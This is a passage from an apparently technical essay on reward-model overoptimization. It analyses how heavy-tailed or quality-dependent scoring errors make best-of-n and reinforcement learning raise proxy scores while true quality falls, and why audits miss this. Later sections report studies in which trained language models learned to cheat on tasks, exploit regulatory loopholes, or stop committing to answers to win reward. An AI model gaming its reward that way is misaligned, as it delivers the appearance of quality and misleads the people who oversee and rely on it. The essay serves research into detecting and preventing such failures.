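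Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term for cases where selection reaches a region in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may be an approximation that was accurate only over the observed range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always favors longer answers. The model learns to give longer answers higher scores, even at lengths where extra text no longer helps.

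Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't make true reward fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues observed such falls and expect that extremal Goodhart was the main cause. Auditors can measure regressional error on ordinary responses, because the slope of true reward against score is the same everywhere. This method misses extremal error, which appears only in responses unlike the ordinary ones.

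### When higher scores stop helping

Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection even if the relationship between quality and error stays the same. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains this by considering how a response is most likely to reach a high total. Suppose quality and error have the same distribution and must add up to 6. If both are standard normal, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as 6 and 0. If both have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, the uneven split is about 2.8 times as likely as the even one. For a total of 100, it is 63 times as likely. With heavy tails, high scores therefore come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error. If one of the two has a sufficiently heavier tail, it accounts for nearly all the high scores.

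Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. They model optimization as keeping only responses that score at least t, picking one of them at random, and then raising t. Their theorem on heavy-tailed errors has four assumptions:

- R and X are independent.
- R has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does. A very large sum then nearly always contains one very large error.
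- R has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(R > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under these assumptions, the expected true reward of the selected response returns to the average over all responses as t grows.

The proof examines how selection changes the probability of each value of the true reward R. A response with true reward r passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − r. If the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x³ and t is 1,000, a response with a true reward of 2 is only 0.6% more likely to pass than one with a true reward of 0. Selection therefore barely changes the distribution of ordinary true rewards. It could still favor responses whose true reward is close to t, or responses that combine a moderately high true reward with a moderately large error, but the proof shows that both kinds are too rare to affect the average.

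For example, suppose the true reward R is standard normal and the error X follows the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one response in 940 has an error above 10, but only about one in 10²³ has a true reward above 10. Nearly every response that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true reward and a huge error. Statisticians have known for decades that the tails of distributions can determine whether a surprising observation or the prior dominates an inference. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) cites work on this question from the 1970s.

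The theorem on light-tailed errors also requires independence. It assumes that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero, which means the tail falls faster than any exponential, and that R has a finite mean but no upper limit. The expected true reward of the selected responses then grows without limit as t rises. For any level c, a response with a true reward below c needs an error above t − c to pass, while one with a true reward above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the extra unit of error becomes so improbable that nearly all the selected responses have true rewards above c. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, because each extra unit of error makes them rarer by the same factor.

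Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems by simulating best-of-n for n up to 65,536. They gave the true reward twice the standard deviation of the error, which makes the correlation between score and true reward about 0.89. With normal errors, true reward rose over the whole range of n. With lognormal or Student-t errors it rose and then fell, and in five of six combinations the decline began at an n of around 100 or 1,000. With Lévy errors, which have infinite variance, selection never did noticeably better than random choice. An auditor would consider a correlation of 0.89 excellent but could not have predicted these declines from it.

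Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart", by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, where a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The result can't be worse than that if the error is independent of the true reward, because a better response is then always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given score threshold. The responses that pass are therefore at least as good on average as random ones. Best-of-n gives more weight to higher-scoring responses, so it can't do worse than random choice at any n.

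However, some real reward models have done worse, including OASST on mathematics problems and three others on programming problems. Whether their errors were light-tailed or heavy-tailed, they can't have been independent of quality.

### True rewards with a maximum

The theorem on light-tailed errors requires a true reward with no upper limit, but an answer can't be more than correct. Gui and colleagues prove a version for bounded true rewards, which is simplest when R is 0 or 1 with equal odds. A response with score s is then either a correct one with an error of s − 1 or an incorrect one with an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

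odds that the response is correct = p(s − 1) / p(s)

where p is the density of the error. The table gives the resulting probability for three kinds of error: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution (an exponential in both directions) with scale 1, and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
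| 1 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 73.1% | 51.0% |

An incorrect response needs one more unit of error than a correct one to reach the same score, so the odds that a response with that score is correct depend on how much rarer the larger error is. A normal error of 10 is about 13,000 times as rare as one of 9, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. A Laplace error becomes e times as rare with each additional unit, so the odds stay at about 2.7 to 1 however high the score is. A Student-t error of 100 is only 4% rarer than one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of correctness, and the probability that the response is correct is close to the 50% it was before scoring.

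These three outcomes hold for any bounded true reward if the errors are independent. As n grows, the average true reward from best-of-n approaches the maximum with normal errors, a plateau between the average and the maximum with Laplace errors, and the original average with Student-t errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same plateau for exponential errors when the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The plateau can be close to the maximum if the errors are small. In the binary example, reducing the scale of the Laplace errors from 1 to 0.25 raises it from 73.1% to 98.2%. With normal or Student-t errors, the scale affects only how quickly best-of-n approaches its limit.

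With Student-t errors, accuracy peaks early. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n as 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the scale of the errors lowers the peak but barely changes the n at which it occurs. Accuracy then declines slowly. For the Student-t errors in the table, their formulas give about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000.

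Heavy-tailed errors can have this effect even when they are rare. Suppose the error is normal on all but one response in 100,000, chosen at random, and Student-t on that one. At n = 1,000, the rare errors can change accuracy by at most one percentage point. But nearly all of the highest scores come from them, so as n grows, accuracy eventually returns to 50% rather than approaching 100%. If the heavy-tailed errors were rarer, this would still happen, but at a larger n.

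### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theory on 162 simulated reward models, which combined:

- three distributions of true reward (uniform, binary and normal)
- nine kinds of error (normal, Laplace, six Student-t distributions and one that multiplies the true reward)
- six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95

For each one, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only if the fall from the peak to n = 512 was statistically significant, which it was in 69 of the 162 cases.

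The main set used a uniform true reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a decline in true reward. Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at n = 512. That distribution is also heavy-tailed, but the advantage over random choice fades in proportion to n^(−1/30), which is still 0.81 at n = 512. For 2.5 degrees of freedom, the corresponding factor is 0.08. A developer who knows only that a tail is heavy therefore can't tell whether the decline will come at a practical n.

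Higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later decline from 0.50 to 0.30. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the decline was only 0.02.

These results also suggest that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is too strict. They advise against selecting a share of candidates smaller than √(ρ^(−2) − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This minimum share is about a third at a correlation of 0.95. At a correlation of 0.5 it exceeds 1, so following the rule would mean not selecting at all, but in the simulation with 2.5 degrees of freedom, best-of-12 clearly beat random choice at that correlation.

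Gui and colleagues chose the error distributions themselves, so their simulations test the theory and show when its limits start to matter, but not what kind of errors trained reward models make.

### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these theorems. Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post described a human expert who judges research proposals well until one of them is cleverly manipulative. The expert's error on that proposal is not random noise. One of the two authors, replying to the earlier objection that a return to the average isn't very bad, wrote that they had assumed independence to study regressional Goodhart, and that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

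Measured scores also contradict the independence assumption. In Yano and colleagues' tests, incorrect responses had higher score variance than correct ones in at least 71% of cases. If errors were independent of correctness, each group would have the higher variance about half the time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependent errors also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, because the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed.

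Some kinds of dependence would show up in an ordinary audit. If R and X are jointly normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for the slope of true reward against score is

(Var(R) + c) / (Var(R) + Var(X) + 2c)

The slope can be negative only if the error varies more than the true reward and the reward model strongly underrates good responses relative to bad ones. Because the slope is the same at every score, a negative slope would put preference accuracy below 50%, which even a small audit would probably reveal.

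Other kinds of error are harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality. The true reward is standard normal. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other responses have no error. A score above 6 is then over a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large error as from an excellent response. Kwa and colleagues say expected true reward approaches 0 as the score threshold rises, but it approaches 1, because responses near the top of the middling range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their main point still holds. If every response had the same error as the middling ones, expected true reward would grow without limit, so making the reward model more accurate on the best responses prevents them from making up most of the highest-scoring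 responses.

The outcome is worse if the largest errors fall on the worst responses. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose standard deviation σ(r) depends on the true reward r. The logarithm of the density of a score s is then

−s² / (2σ(r)²) + s · r / σ(r)² + terms that don't grow with s

If σ is the same for every response, so is the first term, and the second term favors responses with the highest true reward. If σ varies, the first term eventually dominates because it grows with s², and it favors the responses with the largest σ. If true reward is bounded, the true reward of best-of-n therefore approaches the level at which scores are noisiest. If that level is below average, best-of-n does worse than random choice once n is large enough, even though every error is normally distributed.

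They tested this with 12 more simulations, again with a uniform true reward, which ranges from −1.73 to 1.73. In six, the error grew with quality, and true reward was highest at n = 512, the largest n tested. In the other six, the worst responses had errors about 7.4 times as large as the best ones. True reward declined significantly in four of these, at correlations of 0.5 to 0.8, after peaking at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest fall was 1.94, and since no response is worth more than 1.73, true reward must have ended below 0, the average for random choice. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the decline would begin only beyond n = 512.

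At a correlation of 0.8, the failing reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. A reward model with the same correlation but equally large errors at every level of quality would rank about 80% correctly but would be safe at every n. Choosing by preference accuracy would therefore select the reward model that eventually does worse than random choice.

Unequal errors aren't always harmful. In one group of the 162 simulations, the error grew in proportion to the absolute value of the true reward. The best and worst responses then had equally noisy scores, so the best ones were still more likely to get the highest scores, and best-of-n kept improving when true rewards were uniformly or normally distributed.

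With dependent errors, the weight of the tail can also be misleading. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest on the worst responses, with a true reward that averages 1 and can't fall below 0. As the score threshold rises, expected true reward falls to 0, and it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. They conclude that a lighter tail makes the problem worse, but a lighter tail also means that fewer responses reach any given threshold. Best-of-n depends on the share of responses selected, and for a given share the weight of the tail makes no difference. The top 1% have an average true reward of about 0.01 however heavy the tail is.

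In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier for worse responses. As selection gets stronger, expected true reward falls without limit. An auditor who measured only the mean and variance of the error at each level of true reward couldn't distinguish this reward model from one with independent normal errors, for which expected true reward rises without limit.

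## What policy training finds beyond sampling

Best-of-n never changes the policy it samples from, so a rare error stays rare no matter how many prompts it answers. Reinforcement learning starts from the same samples, but each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next batch comes from the updated policy. Suppose again that one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score. A batch of 500 prompts with 16 responses each has about a 55% chance of containing at least one of these. If every later update doubled their odds, fourteen updates would raise their share of all responses from 0.01% to 62%.

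Training can also move in steps toward responses too rare to appear in any feasible sample from the reference policy. If a reward model favors length, as WebGPT's did, a policy that averages 100 tokens first learns to write 150, and its longest samples then reach 200 or more. An auditor who grades the reference policy's samples therefore learns less about training than about best-of-n.

### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

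Gao and colleagues made the foundational measurements of overoptimization under both best-of-n and PPO. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the labelers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the true reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they used each method to optimize a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with no KL penalty in most PPO runs.

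The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold reward of the initial policy to zero, they found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had smaller β, and a single α fit all sizes under reinforcement learning. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small distances.

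The peaks occur where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β log d − β for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is even more sensitive to β because it depends exponentially on α/β. A modest error in estimating β can therefore make a harmful amount of optimization look safe.

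Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well in tests up to n = 60,000. However, 60 times as many candidates increase d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The proxy score, which a developer can observe without gold labels, was harder to predict than the gold reward. Fitting α and β also requires gold rewards at several levels of optimization, so an auditor who has only an average over unoptimized responses can't use the curves to forecast the fall in gold reward.

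### Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. The divergence of best-of-n grows only logarithmically with n. Under reinforcement learning without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

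This doesn't mean that training was safer at a given level of optimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially.

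Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It made the run settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner. This result could depend on the training settings, since training with Laidlaw and colleagues' well-tuned penalty ended with a far higher true reward than training without one.

Collecting new comparisons during training might help more. Suppose a developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, and suppose α and β stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

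R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term represents the benefit of retraining. It moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. This can't hold for large k, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't test the prediction.

### Does equal validation loss mean equal robustness?

One result from Gao and colleagues supports average-case audits. They suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of whether more parameters or more data had produced that loss. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 for many combinations of model size and data size, and found what they call weak evidence for this. Validation loss is an average over held-out comparisons, so if the hypothesis held generally, an ordinary audit would be enough to rank reward models by the harm they do under optimization.

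However, the experiment's conditions were unusually favorable to average-case measurement. The held-out pairs came from the policy that the researchers later optimized, and the gold model that labeled them also judged the results. The proxies shared one architecture and one training method, so their errors were probably similar in kind and differed mainly in size. If so, average error and error among top-scoring responses should shrink together. The experiment also used best-of-n rather than reinforcement learning.

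*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of language model that read two stories and write a verdict. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges give just the verdict. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. The thinking judges agreed with it more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet when the researchers trained policies on the verdicts, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The average gap between the policies' peak ratings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated policy wins about two comparisons in three.

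Accuracy was misleading even between two checkpoints of the same judge. One thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more of their gains by the end of the run, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for policies trained by non-thinking judges.

These results count against a general rule that equal average performance means equal robustness, but they depend on the gold judge, which was itself an answer-only model and so may share preferences with the answer-only judges. In a small check with a different judge, the answer-only policies won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to a tie. Policies with high gold ratings could also lose variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A judge that compares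 two stories at a time cannot directly penalize this repetition.

### What later measurements changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. These policies deteriorated at high KL divergence in much the same way, often before training had completed one pass through the dataset.

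The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Under Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130, while one half its size peaked around step 320. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the first is measured in divergence and the second in steps, and a larger policy may move further per step. But the larger policy was riskier for a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy.

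Gao and colleagues had also found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

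where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about the others, so the best an optimizer can do is to find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm. Optimization beyond K ≈ log(pM) can't increase the gain. The formula is only an upper limit, so it implies a plateau and doesn't predict how far true reward will fall afterward.

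The test of the law used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's peak was the highest gold reward reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. A plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth is clearly slow. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses by their scores, to imitate reinforcement learning, gave similar results. That procedure can't generate new responses, so the law remains untested for a policy in training.

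### A small KL divergence can hide a large gain in score

If a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit it heavily with a very small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as you like. So although Gao and colleagues found clean curves using KL divergence within one method, a small divergence doesn't always mean little exploitation.

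The proof moves a small amount of probability to very high scores. Suppose the probability of a score of at least t is t^(−2), for t of 1 or more, so that the average score is 2. One response in a million then scores at least 1,000, and these responses average 2,000. Raising their combined probability to one in a thousand, while keeping their relative probabilities the same and scaling down all other probabilities slightly, increases the average score by about 0.001 · 2,000 = 2, which doubles it.

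The boosted responses became 1,000 times as likely, so they contribute 0.001 · log 1,000, or 0.0069, to the KL divergence. All other responses became about 0.1% less likely and contribute −0.0010. The total is 0.006 nats.

For a general t, raising the probability of a score above t from 1/t² to 1/t still adds about 2 to the average, but requires a KL divergence of only about (log t − 1)/t nats. At t = 1,000,000, that is 0.000013 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to one in 10,000 would add about 200 points to the average, with a divergence of 0.0017 nats.

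Nothing like this can happen when scores are normally distributed. Shifting a normal distribution with variance 1 upward by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, the smallest possible for that increase in the mean. A divergence of 0.006 nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2 · 0.006), or about 0.11. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed scores in general, the gain in average score must approach zero as the KL divergence does.

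The construction also extends from scores to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. For any reweighting of complete responses, one can calculate the next-token probabilities that produce it, so a policy with the desired distribution exists. This part of the argument doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality, unlike the theorems on selecting responses above a threshold.

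The policy in the example would do little direct harm. Only about one response in 1,000 differs from what the reference policy would have written, so if true reward is between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most about 0.001. But the average score doubles, and a developer who saw this at a divergence of 0.006 nats might conclude that a tiny change had made the policy much better.

### Such policies exist, but training need not find them

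Kwa and colleagues note that their low-divergence policies are only one family among many with high scores, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A run would first have to sample responses that occur once in a million. Once it had found them, it would probably not stop at raising their share to one in a thousand, because raising it to 1% would add another 18 points of average score while adding less than 0.08 nats of divergence. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. The theorem shows that a small KL divergence is not enough reason to trust a high score, but it doesn't imply that training will end at a small divergence.

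They also searched directly for text that scores highly on Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, using a method that changes tokens to raise the score. The best text they found scored only about 2.2, and its log-probability under the reference policy, Llama 2-chat, was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, about the same as best-of-n with 1.7 million candidates, but would gain less than 0.03 points of average score. The search did not find the kind of exploit that the theorem describes, which gains a lot of reward for little KL divergence. A stronger search might still find one, because there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

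### Why best-of-n avoids the extreme case

At t = 1,000, the policy in the example makes a few responses 1,000 times as likely and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Best-of-n would need about 1,000 candidates to boost those responses as much, and it would also shift the probabilities of all the others, giving a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Even best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, more than 30 times the example policy's, and it raises the average of the same heavy-tailed scores by only 0.67, a third of the policy's gain.

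Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this difference into a bound. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which for an order a above 1 is

D_a = log(average of w^a) / (a − 1)

where w is again the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the reference policy. For a = 2, it is the logarithm of the quantity 1 + χ² that bounded the average error in an earlier section. In the example, the boosted responses have w = 1,000 and an old probability of one in a million, so they add 1 to the average of w². Everything else adds about 1 as well. The divergence is therefore log 2, or 0.69 nats, and it stays there as t grows, even though the KL divergence goes to zero.

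Their bounds apply if the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential one has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. The gain in average score is then at most on the order of the Rényi divergence raised to the power 1/θ. For best-of-n, that divergence is roughly log n, so the gain grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates quadruples this bound. Best-of-n therefore avoids the severe failure, in which the score grows without limit while the divergence approaches zero.

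This bound applies only to the proxy reward. Best-of-n can still select responses whose high scores come entirely from errors, and the true reward can fall. The tail condition also excludes power laws such as the t^(−2) tail in the example, for which the highest of n scores grows like √n.

### Training depends on more than the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on four versions of the proxy, which they made by raising its scores to the power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The order of the responses doesn't change, so the four versions have the same preference accuracy, the same average true reward at every score quantile and the same results under best-of-n at every n.

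The researchers trained policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. They estimated the true reward with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty and the transformed scores, the true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and then leveled off. Part of this stability may come from a stricter penalty, since every run used the same penalty weight and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence.

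The heavy tails here were artificial, and the researchers don't claim that real reward models have them. But they do show that an audit based only on rankings, even one that carefully grades the top-scoring responses, can miss the size of a winning margin, which matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n sampling.

### A legal-reasoning run with a tiny recorded divergence

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report in *Better Call Reward* that accuracy fell at a KL divergence below 0.01. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-built proxy rewarded citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They capped each of the three features, so the score had a maximum and couldn't be heavy-tailed.

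| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The test set is small. The fall from 50.0% to 33.3% is a difference of 14 questions, or only a little over two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent samples. It also comes from a single run.

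The logged divergence calls for even more caution. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than √(KL/2). If the log reports nats per response, accuracy could differ from its initial value by at most about 6 points at a divergence of 0.00725 and about 2 points at 0.00093. Accuracy could then fall by no more than about 8 points between steps 15 and 45, half the measured fall. Sampling noise might explain the excess, or the log might report an average per token, as GRPO software commonly does. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in the run, so 0.00725 nats per token would be about 1 nat per response, enough to allow a fall of 70 points. The run is therefore weak evidence that a negligible change in the policy can do serious harm, since a small number in a training log doesn't necessarily mean the change was negligible.

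The later collapse is clear. After 476 steps, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. Accuracy fell mainly because the model stopped giving answers. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" on the last line, and the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, so the last line may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether that happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer.

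In either case, one response in ten already lacked an answer before training, so an auditor who read 50 samples would almost certainly have seen a few. The auditor could not have learned from those samples that training would raise the share to nine in ten.

### The worst error available and the error a search reaches

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize against a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its samples, and editing its prompt. For each method, the paper distinguishes the largest overestimate of true reward among all the policies the method could produce from the overestimate that a search actually reaches. If one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst case is at least as bad. The overestimate it actually reaches may still be smaller, because the search may never come near the worst case.

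Distance from the starting policy doesn't determine how much the proxy overestimates reward either. In Wahi's counterexample, the starting policy chooses among three outputs with equal probability. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1, so it overestimates the policy's average reward by 0.33. For a policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 0.28 nats from the start, the overestimate falls to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 0.40 and lowering only the third's gives a policy just 0.013 nats from the start, but the overestimate rises to 0.40.

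A larger example has five outputs and two proxies, with these probabilities and rewards:

| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The worst overestimate is 0.9 for both proxies, on output e for A and on output a for B. The average true reward starts at 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it toward 0.10 as it concentrates on the rare output e. As the KL penalty weakens, the best policy's average true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls, but only to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi considers. KL-penalized optimization can in principle produce any distribution over the five outputs, including the worst, but it does less harm here than best-of-n.

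Under proxy B, the error is on the most common output, and true reward falls as either method concentrates on that output. A restricted method, meant to resemble a limited change of prompt, ends with a true reward of 0.60 under A but 0.04 under B. It is too limited to concentrate on the rare error under A, but it can concentrate on the common one under B. Because Wahi chose the numbers and ran no new experiments on language models, the example shows only that these outcomes are possible.

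Wahi describes a similar effect from a small prompt edit in a production system. The edit raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

Training experiments confirm that a policy may not learn to exploit an error in its reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two runs in which the reward favored an irrelevant habit, a polite closing in one and a rigid format for medical questions in the other. Neither policy learned to exploit the error in the usual training time, probably because the policies rarely showed these habits to begin with, so training had few examples to reinforce. They might have learned to do so in a longer run.

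In other settings, training finds more than a search that does not change the model's weights. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning found loopholes in regulations without being told to look for them. These loopholes were more novel, more specific and more feasible than those found by the other search methods.

The starting policy can determine which of these outcomes occurs, even if its initial behavior gives no sign of it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight language models on a task where they could earn the reward by cheating, and only two learned to cheat. It then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) contained cheating. An audit after this fine-tuning, but before reinforcement learning, would have found almost no cheating. Yet all of these models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement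 learning, and two reached rates of 80–90%. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs, also found that a model's initial tendency to hack doesn't by itself determine when hacking starts.

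## Estimating a tail from limited samples

An audit that finds no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a share p of responses fail, N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this probability is about 5%, so an auditor who sees 1,000 passes can rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. For any large N, the 95% upper bound is about 3/N.

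Even with a failure rate no higher than the 0.3% limit, a developer who draws many more responses may still encounter failures. At a rate of 0.3%, another 1,000 draws would contain at least one failure 95% of the time. The true rate may well be lower, since 0.3% is the highest rate the audit leaves open. An auditor who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would put the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 draws at about 50%.

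Suppose a failure is a worthless response that the reward model scores above all the others, so that best-of-n returns one whenever the candidates include one. If an audit of N responses finds no failures, we can take the 95% upper confidence bound as the failure rate. Keeping the risk per prompt below 5% at that rate limits n to about N/58. An audit of 1,000 responses with no failures is therefore enough for best-of-17, while best-of-1,000 would need about 58,000 responses with no failures.

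Auditors can do better by grading only responses with high scores. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000,000 responses and grades 1,000 random ones from the top 1%. If all of them pass, failures make up at most 0.3% of that slice, or 0.003% of all responses. A random sample would need 100,000 grades to give an equally strong limit. But the 1,000 graded responses would include only about one from the top 0.001%, and best-of-100,000 selects a response from that range 63% of the time.

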